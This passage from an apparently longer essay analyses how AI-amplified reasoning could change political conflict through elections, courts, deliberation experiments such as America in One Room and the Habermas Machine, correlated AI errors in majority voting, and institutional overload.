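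Some evidence suggests this would help. RTLM seems to have had the most effect in villages where literacy and education were low, though Yanagizawa-Drott calls this only suggestive. Educated villagers may have reasoned better, or they may simply have had newspapers to compare with the broadcasts. But learned judges believed the *Malleus*, and Nazi radio won support in well-schooled Germany. Education doesn't seem to protect people reliably when every respected authority tells them the same thing.

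Most of these studies also compare places that had a signal with places that didn't, so they measure the effect of a medium that reaches some people and not others. That is closer to uneven amplification than to amplifying nearly everyone. If everyone in Rwanda had been able to hear RTLM, the militias might have found more recruits, or fewer uninformed villages left to persuade. We can't determine which by comparing villages that had reception with villages where hills blocked it.

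AI assistants combine both kinds of technology, because they help people think and also carry messages that their owners can shape, as the persuasion experiments showed. Unlike a radio listener, someone using an assistant can question it, ask for the opposing case or compare its answers with a competitor's. Those advantages disappear if a ruler controls the only assistant available. Even where people can choose between several assistants, they need a peaceful way to act on what they learn.

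## How democratic institutions change the effect

Elections, courts, legislatures and a free press let people compete for power and argue over policy without violence, provided the losers accept the result. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. A defeated party must stay out of power, which is hard when it has money, organisers and millions of angry supporters.

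### Why losers accept defeat

Suppose a party that has just lost an election values each term in office at 10 points. If it accepts the result and has a 40% chance of winning next time, it can expect 4 points over this term and the next. If it tries to seize power instead, it has a 30% chance of holding office for both terms, but loses 4 points whether or not it succeeds. Its expected gain from fighting is 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2 points, so it does better to accept the result. But if the winners rig the rules and cut its chance of winning next time to 10%, accepting the result is worth only 1 point, and the party does better to fight.

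Amplification could shift this calculation in either direction. A more far-sighted party gives more weight to the next election, as the more able students at Warwick gave more weight to later rounds. But if better planning raised the chance of a successful seizure from 30% to 45%, fighting would be worth 5 points, and even a fair election would no longer keep the peace. To prevent that, the people defending the government would have to improve as fast as the plotters.

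Whether people accept a loss also depends on whether they think the process was fair (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, *Position*, 2026). People with greater cognitive ability will examine the process more closely when they lose, and may find real bias or only better excuses for rejecting the result. After the 2020 American presidential election, Donald Trump's campaign and its allies filed about 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them. The courts settled who would take office, but many of Trump's voters still believed the election had been stolen, and a crowd stormed the Capitol.

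Each institution can gain or suffer when the people using it become more capable.

| Institution | How it settles disputes | What abler people improve | What they make harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters choose who decides until the next vote | Judging a government's record | Resisting skilful campaigns |
| Courts | A judge applies a rule and explains the decision | Presenting good claims | Keeping up with the number of claims |
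| Legislatures | Members trade concessions | Finding trades | Stopping members from blocking everything |
| Free press | Journalists expose failures | Checking the evidence | Spotting well-made falsehoods |

These institutions also depend on each other, because a well-informed public has much less influence if it can't remove anyone from office. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that after crop failures and floods, Indian state governments did more to help where more people read newspapers and where politicians faced stronger pressure from voters.

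### Leaders who don't pay for their wars

In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Christopher Blattman argues that leaders are more willing to go to war when they don't suffer the losses themselves. Fearon's bargaining arithmetic shows why. In the earlier example, A expected a 70% chance of victory and losses worth a tenth of the prize, so it would accept 0.60, and B would offer up to 0.65. But if A's ruler personally suffers only a tenth of A's losses, the ruler will hold out for 0.69, which is more than B will offer, so A and B will fight.

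Leaders bear more of the consequences of a war when voters can dismiss them. Amplification should help voters work out who started a war and what losses it caused. It could also weaken their resistance to war, because when drones do the fighting, people lose fewer relatives and may follow the war less closely.

Democracies rarely fight one another, but they fight other kinds of state often enough to show that elections alone don't make a country peaceful. Researchers disagree about whether democracies are more peaceful overall. The peace between democracies might have a cause other than democracy. For example, most democracies since 1945 have been fairly rich, and many were allies against the Soviet Union.

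Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause could fully explain the peace between democracies only if it were at least 47 times as common in pairs of democracies as in other pairs. A trait shared by 3% or more of the other pairs could not be that cause, since 47 times 3% is more than 100%. Their reasoning comes from an old argument about smoking. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as other people, and a gene is the only reason, then the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

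Imai and Lo also checked rival explanations, such as trade and open financial markets, decade by decade. In their supplementary tables, only financial openness in the 1980s met the threshold for explaining the link between democracy and peace, and only under one measure of democracy. Under a different measure, there was no link to explain for deadly disputes in that decade.

This makes a hidden cause unlikely, but it doesn't show that democracy produces peace. Countries may find it easier to become democratic when their neighbours don't threaten them. The result also depends on which countries count as democracies, one of the complications Ratner describes in *Checking In On Democratic Peace*. Even if democracy does prevent wars between democracies, it can't solve the commitment problem with a neighbouring dictatorship, whose ruler can break a promise without facing voters.

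### Countries halfway to democracy

The political scientist Håvard Hegre and colleagues reported in 2001 that civil war was most likely in countries between dictatorship and democracy. Any recent regime change, toward or away from democracy, also raised the risk. But half-democratic countries remained at higher risk even after they had had time to stabilize.

The usual explanation for rebellion in countries between dictatorship and democracy is that people there have enough freedom to organise but little hope of winning peacefully. A harsh dictatorship stops people from organising, while a full democracy gives them a better option than rebellion. If amplification makes the public more capable of forcing concessions from a dictator, it could therefore make rebellion more likely by moving the country into this middle group.

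In 2008, however, James Vreeland showed that part of the finding was circular. Most researchers had used an index called Polity, which scores countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Its coders scored countries partly on how people competed for power, and the category for violent rivalry between factions put a country near the middle. Some countries were scored as "half-democratic" because they were already close to civil war. When Vreeland removed these parts of the index, the extra risk in the middle disappeared.

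More than 100 studies had failed to settle whether countries between dictatorship and democracy are more violent when Zachary Jones and Yonatan Lupu tested the idea again in 2018. They used a statistical method that did not assume the shape of the relationship. They found the most consistent evidence of extra violence in these countries for minor civil conflicts, and none for government repression. So the danger is probably real for small conflicts, but the evidence is too weak to support a rule that dictatorships shouldn't open up.

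A similar claim about wars between countries has held up less well. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that countries with weak institutions are more likely to go to war while becoming democratic, because politicians compete for votes by stirring up nationalism. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson later found that the statistical result depended on a few wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire.

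### How a majority can know more than its members

Democracies also need to make good decisions, because a government that keeps making mistakes gives people more to fight about. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so it is right about 65% of the time.

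With 101 voters who each have a probability *p* of being right, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(101, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>101 − *k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101.

| Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 16% |
| 49% | 42% |
| 51% | 58% |
| 55% | 84% |
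| 60% | 98% |

Voting can multiply the benefit of cognitive amplification. If 101 people vote independently between two options, raising each person's accuracy from 55% to 60% reduces the majority's errors from 16% of decisions to 2%. But if propaganda leaves each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a dam will hold, and not to whether the dam is worth the loss of a valley. It also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe is right and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

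### When everyone asks the same AI

Widespread AI assistance could easily make voters' errors less independent. Suppose that 101 voters are each right 60% of the time when they think for themselves, and that an AI assistant is right 90% of the time. The table shows what happens as more voters copy the assistant's answer.

| Voters who copy the assistant | Average accuracy of a voter | The majority is right |
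|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| All 101 | 90% | 90% |

Individual voters become much more accurate, but their majority decision becomes less accurate. Once 30 of the 101 voters copy the assistant's answer, that answer almost always wins. When it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 71 voters would have to be right to outvote it, which hardly ever happens.

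If the assistant were better, and right 99% of the time, the majority would gain even if everyone copied it. The majority would also gain if voters divided evenly among three assistants with independent errors. If each assistant were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But assistants trained on much the same text probably share many errors.

People also tend to overlook connections between their sources, which Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose five friends, each right 70% of the time, give you the same answer to a yes-or-no question you had no opinion about. If they worked it out separately, you can be almost 99% sure of it. If they all repeated the same assistant's answer, you should be only 70% sure. A country could thus become more confident and less accurate, which could worsen a dispute with another country that relies on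 a different assistant.

### A long weekend in Dallas

Discussion is another way to pool what people know, and it can change how they feel about each other. In September 2019, an experiment called "America in One Room" brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with 844 people who answered the same questions but stayed at home.

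The participants read briefing papers that experts from opposing sides had checked. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions, and each group agreed on questions for panels of experts. The groups didn't have to reach a consensus, and people gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, so they had little reason to pretend to agree with their group.

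Before the weekend, 26 of the proposals had sharply divided Democrats and Republicans. On 19 of those, the parties ended up significantly closer together or on the same side, and some of the changes were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
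| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Feelings toward the other party improved too. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the comparison group hardly changed. People with the most extreme initial opinions warmed to the other party the most, although they also started out the coldest and so had more room to change.

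The briefing papers probably didn't do this alone. In earlier events of this type, people who received the information but didn't take part in discussions changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that making people better informed may not be enough to reduce hostility.

Most of the change didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), the participants' policy views had moved most of the way back ten months later, and the remaining shift was no larger than the change among people who had stayed at home. Their feelings towards the other party had also cooled again. They had spent those months in an unusually bitter election campaign.

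Political engagement lasted longer, though greater engagement doesn't necessarily make people less hostile. After ten months, participants followed the campaign more closely than the comparison group, knew more about who controlled Congress and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. After a year, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the other group. Some of that gap probably existed from the start, because the participants were already more liberal and better educated. But participants with middling views favoured Biden more than their backgrounds and earlier opinions predicted.

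### An AI that drafts common ground

Flying hundreds of people to a hotel to deliberate is expensive, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to AI. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that helped small groups of British people agree on statements about questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The researchers named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people would reach agreement if they reasoned together under ideal conditions.

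The process had four steps:

1. Each person, usually in a group of five, privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One AI model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose the best.
3. The members ranked the leading statements themselves, then wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The AI used the criticisms to draft new versions, and the members voted again.

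In one experiment, a member of each group also acted as a human mediator and wrote a statement, with a bonus for success. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they took minutes to write a statement, while the AI took seconds.

The process also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read each other's opinions, agreement didn't change.

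Opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the AI may not have been essential. The convergence may have come from the procedure, in which a mediator hears everyone privately and then proposes something they can all accept. The AI's statements didn't simply favor the majority, though. Dissenters made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views carried 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

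The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers measured opinions only immediately before and after the discussions, so nobody knows whether these changes lasted longer than those in Dallas.

### Making deliberation larger

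The Habermas Machine worked with groups of five, but a country has millions of people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that a statement acceptable to thousands could be too bland to mean anything. It suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables into ten clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. Residents could check what happened to their views at every stage, but nobody has yet shown that this method works.

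AI can also reduce the need for human moderators. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a video platform at Stanford that manages the speaker queue and privately nudges quiet people to contribute. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. But Gelauff and colleagues haven't been able to reproduce the coffee breaks and shared meals where people who disagree get to know each other.

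Another approach is to help people think about an issue before they discuss it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy such as police use of facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

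The chatbot groups had better discussions, according to an AI judge that scored how well people justified their views and how respectfully they treated each other's. About 62% of these groups scored above the typical video group, but the benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. People who reflected alone had no better discussions than the video group, and their opinions became slightly more extreme before the discussion. Because people no longer had the chatbot during the discussions, the result is some of the most direct evidence that a tool can improve how people reason with each other. But most differences between the groups in understanding and empathy had faded after the discussions, partly because people in the other groups had caught up by talking to each other.

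Critics doubt that larger deliberation is feasible or even desirable. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't give participants more time to read and write, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save effort, but people may never come to understand their opponents if software deliberates for them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion run by AI. Sceptics who stay away have little reason to accept the result.

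A deeper objection is that a system built to maximise agreement is at odds with deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews this argument, along with other critics' fear that such systems take the politics out of political questions. For example, landlords and tenants could both approve the statement "housing should be fair" and still disagree about the rent. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it for that reason.

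### Capable factions and overloaded offices

People who understand an institution's rules better can also exploit them better. Suppose 50 voters live in five districts of ten, and 20 of them support one party. If that party draws the boundaries so that six of its supporters live in each of three districts, it wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. Software has made such maps much easier to design.

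Computing has also made partisan gerrymanders easier to expose. In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court struck down the state's congressional map after an expert compared it with hundreds of maps drawn by computer without regard to party. A year later, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, so challengers can use this evidence against such maps only in state courts.

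People can exploit some rules even when everybody reasons perfectly. Suppose three equal blocs in a parliament must choose between a road, a school and a tax cut. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the school, then the tax cut, then the road, and the third prefers the tax cut, then the road, then the school. The road beats the school by two blocs to one, the school beats the tax cut, and the tax cut beats the road. If the chair first holds a vote between the school and the tax cut, and then puts the winner against the road, the road wins. A different order produces a different winner. If the members learn to vote tactically, a chair who foresees this can choose another order.

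Factions can also overwhelm an institution without breaking any rule about what they may say. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet access and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent over 7 million under invented names, while a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million in the names of real people. Many of these comments used the same wording, which revealed that they were fake, but a language model can word every comment differently.

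Enríquez and colleagues think AI could also help officials by summarising thousands of comments and grouping similar ones. But they note that such summaries tend to underrepresent minority views. An official who reads only the summary could miss the one comment from someone who knows the plan won't work.

Overload can set in suddenly. Suppose a tribunal can decide an average of 10 cases a week, and 9 arrive. If both numbers vary randomly, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from filing to decision of 1/(10 − 9), or one week. If arrivals rise by a tenth, to 9.9 a week, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.9), or ten weeks. Above 10 a week, the queue grows without limit. If the wait reaches a year, some people who would have waited a week for a judge will settle matters themselves.

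But if the tribunal's staff also become a tenth faster, they can decide 11 cases a week, and the average wait falls to just under a week. The danger therefore comes mainly from the delay between the two changes. A claimant can start using a new AI model the day it is released, as the recent growth in lawsuits without lawyers suggests, but a court may first need new rules, a budget and an act of parliament. Giving judges and officials the same tools as the public would shorten that delay, though a judge who relies on the same assistant as both parties may repeat its mistakes.

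### Direction or only size

Suppose a country's citizens pursue 100 serious grievances a year and 10% of them end in violence. Amplification then doubles the number of grievances they pursue. If courts and elections handle these so well that only 4% turn violent, violent disputes fall from 10 to 8. If the share stays at 10%, they rise to 20. In this example, the total number of disputes doubles either way, but the institutions determine whether violence rises or falls. It falls only if the share that turns violent drops below 5%.

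The historical evidence roughly fits this. In Campante and Chor's data, pressure from educated people without good jobs mostly led to changes of government in countries where voters could replace a leader, while several Middle Eastern countries had revolts instead. But the two groups of countries differed in many other ways, and no experiment has compared cognitive amplification in similar populations under different institutions.

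Democratic institutions seem to have less effect on hostility. Americans have courts, elections and a free press but still intensely dislike the other party. The weekend in Dallas reduced that dislike for a time, but the participants went home to the same parties, news and campaigns.

People can also use democratic institutions to destroy them. Germany in 1932 had elections, independent courts, a free press and good schools. The Nazis became the largest party by winning votes, and Hitler took office legally. Within two months, he had used emergency powers to suspend basic rights and had persuaded and intimidated parliament into letting him make laws without it.
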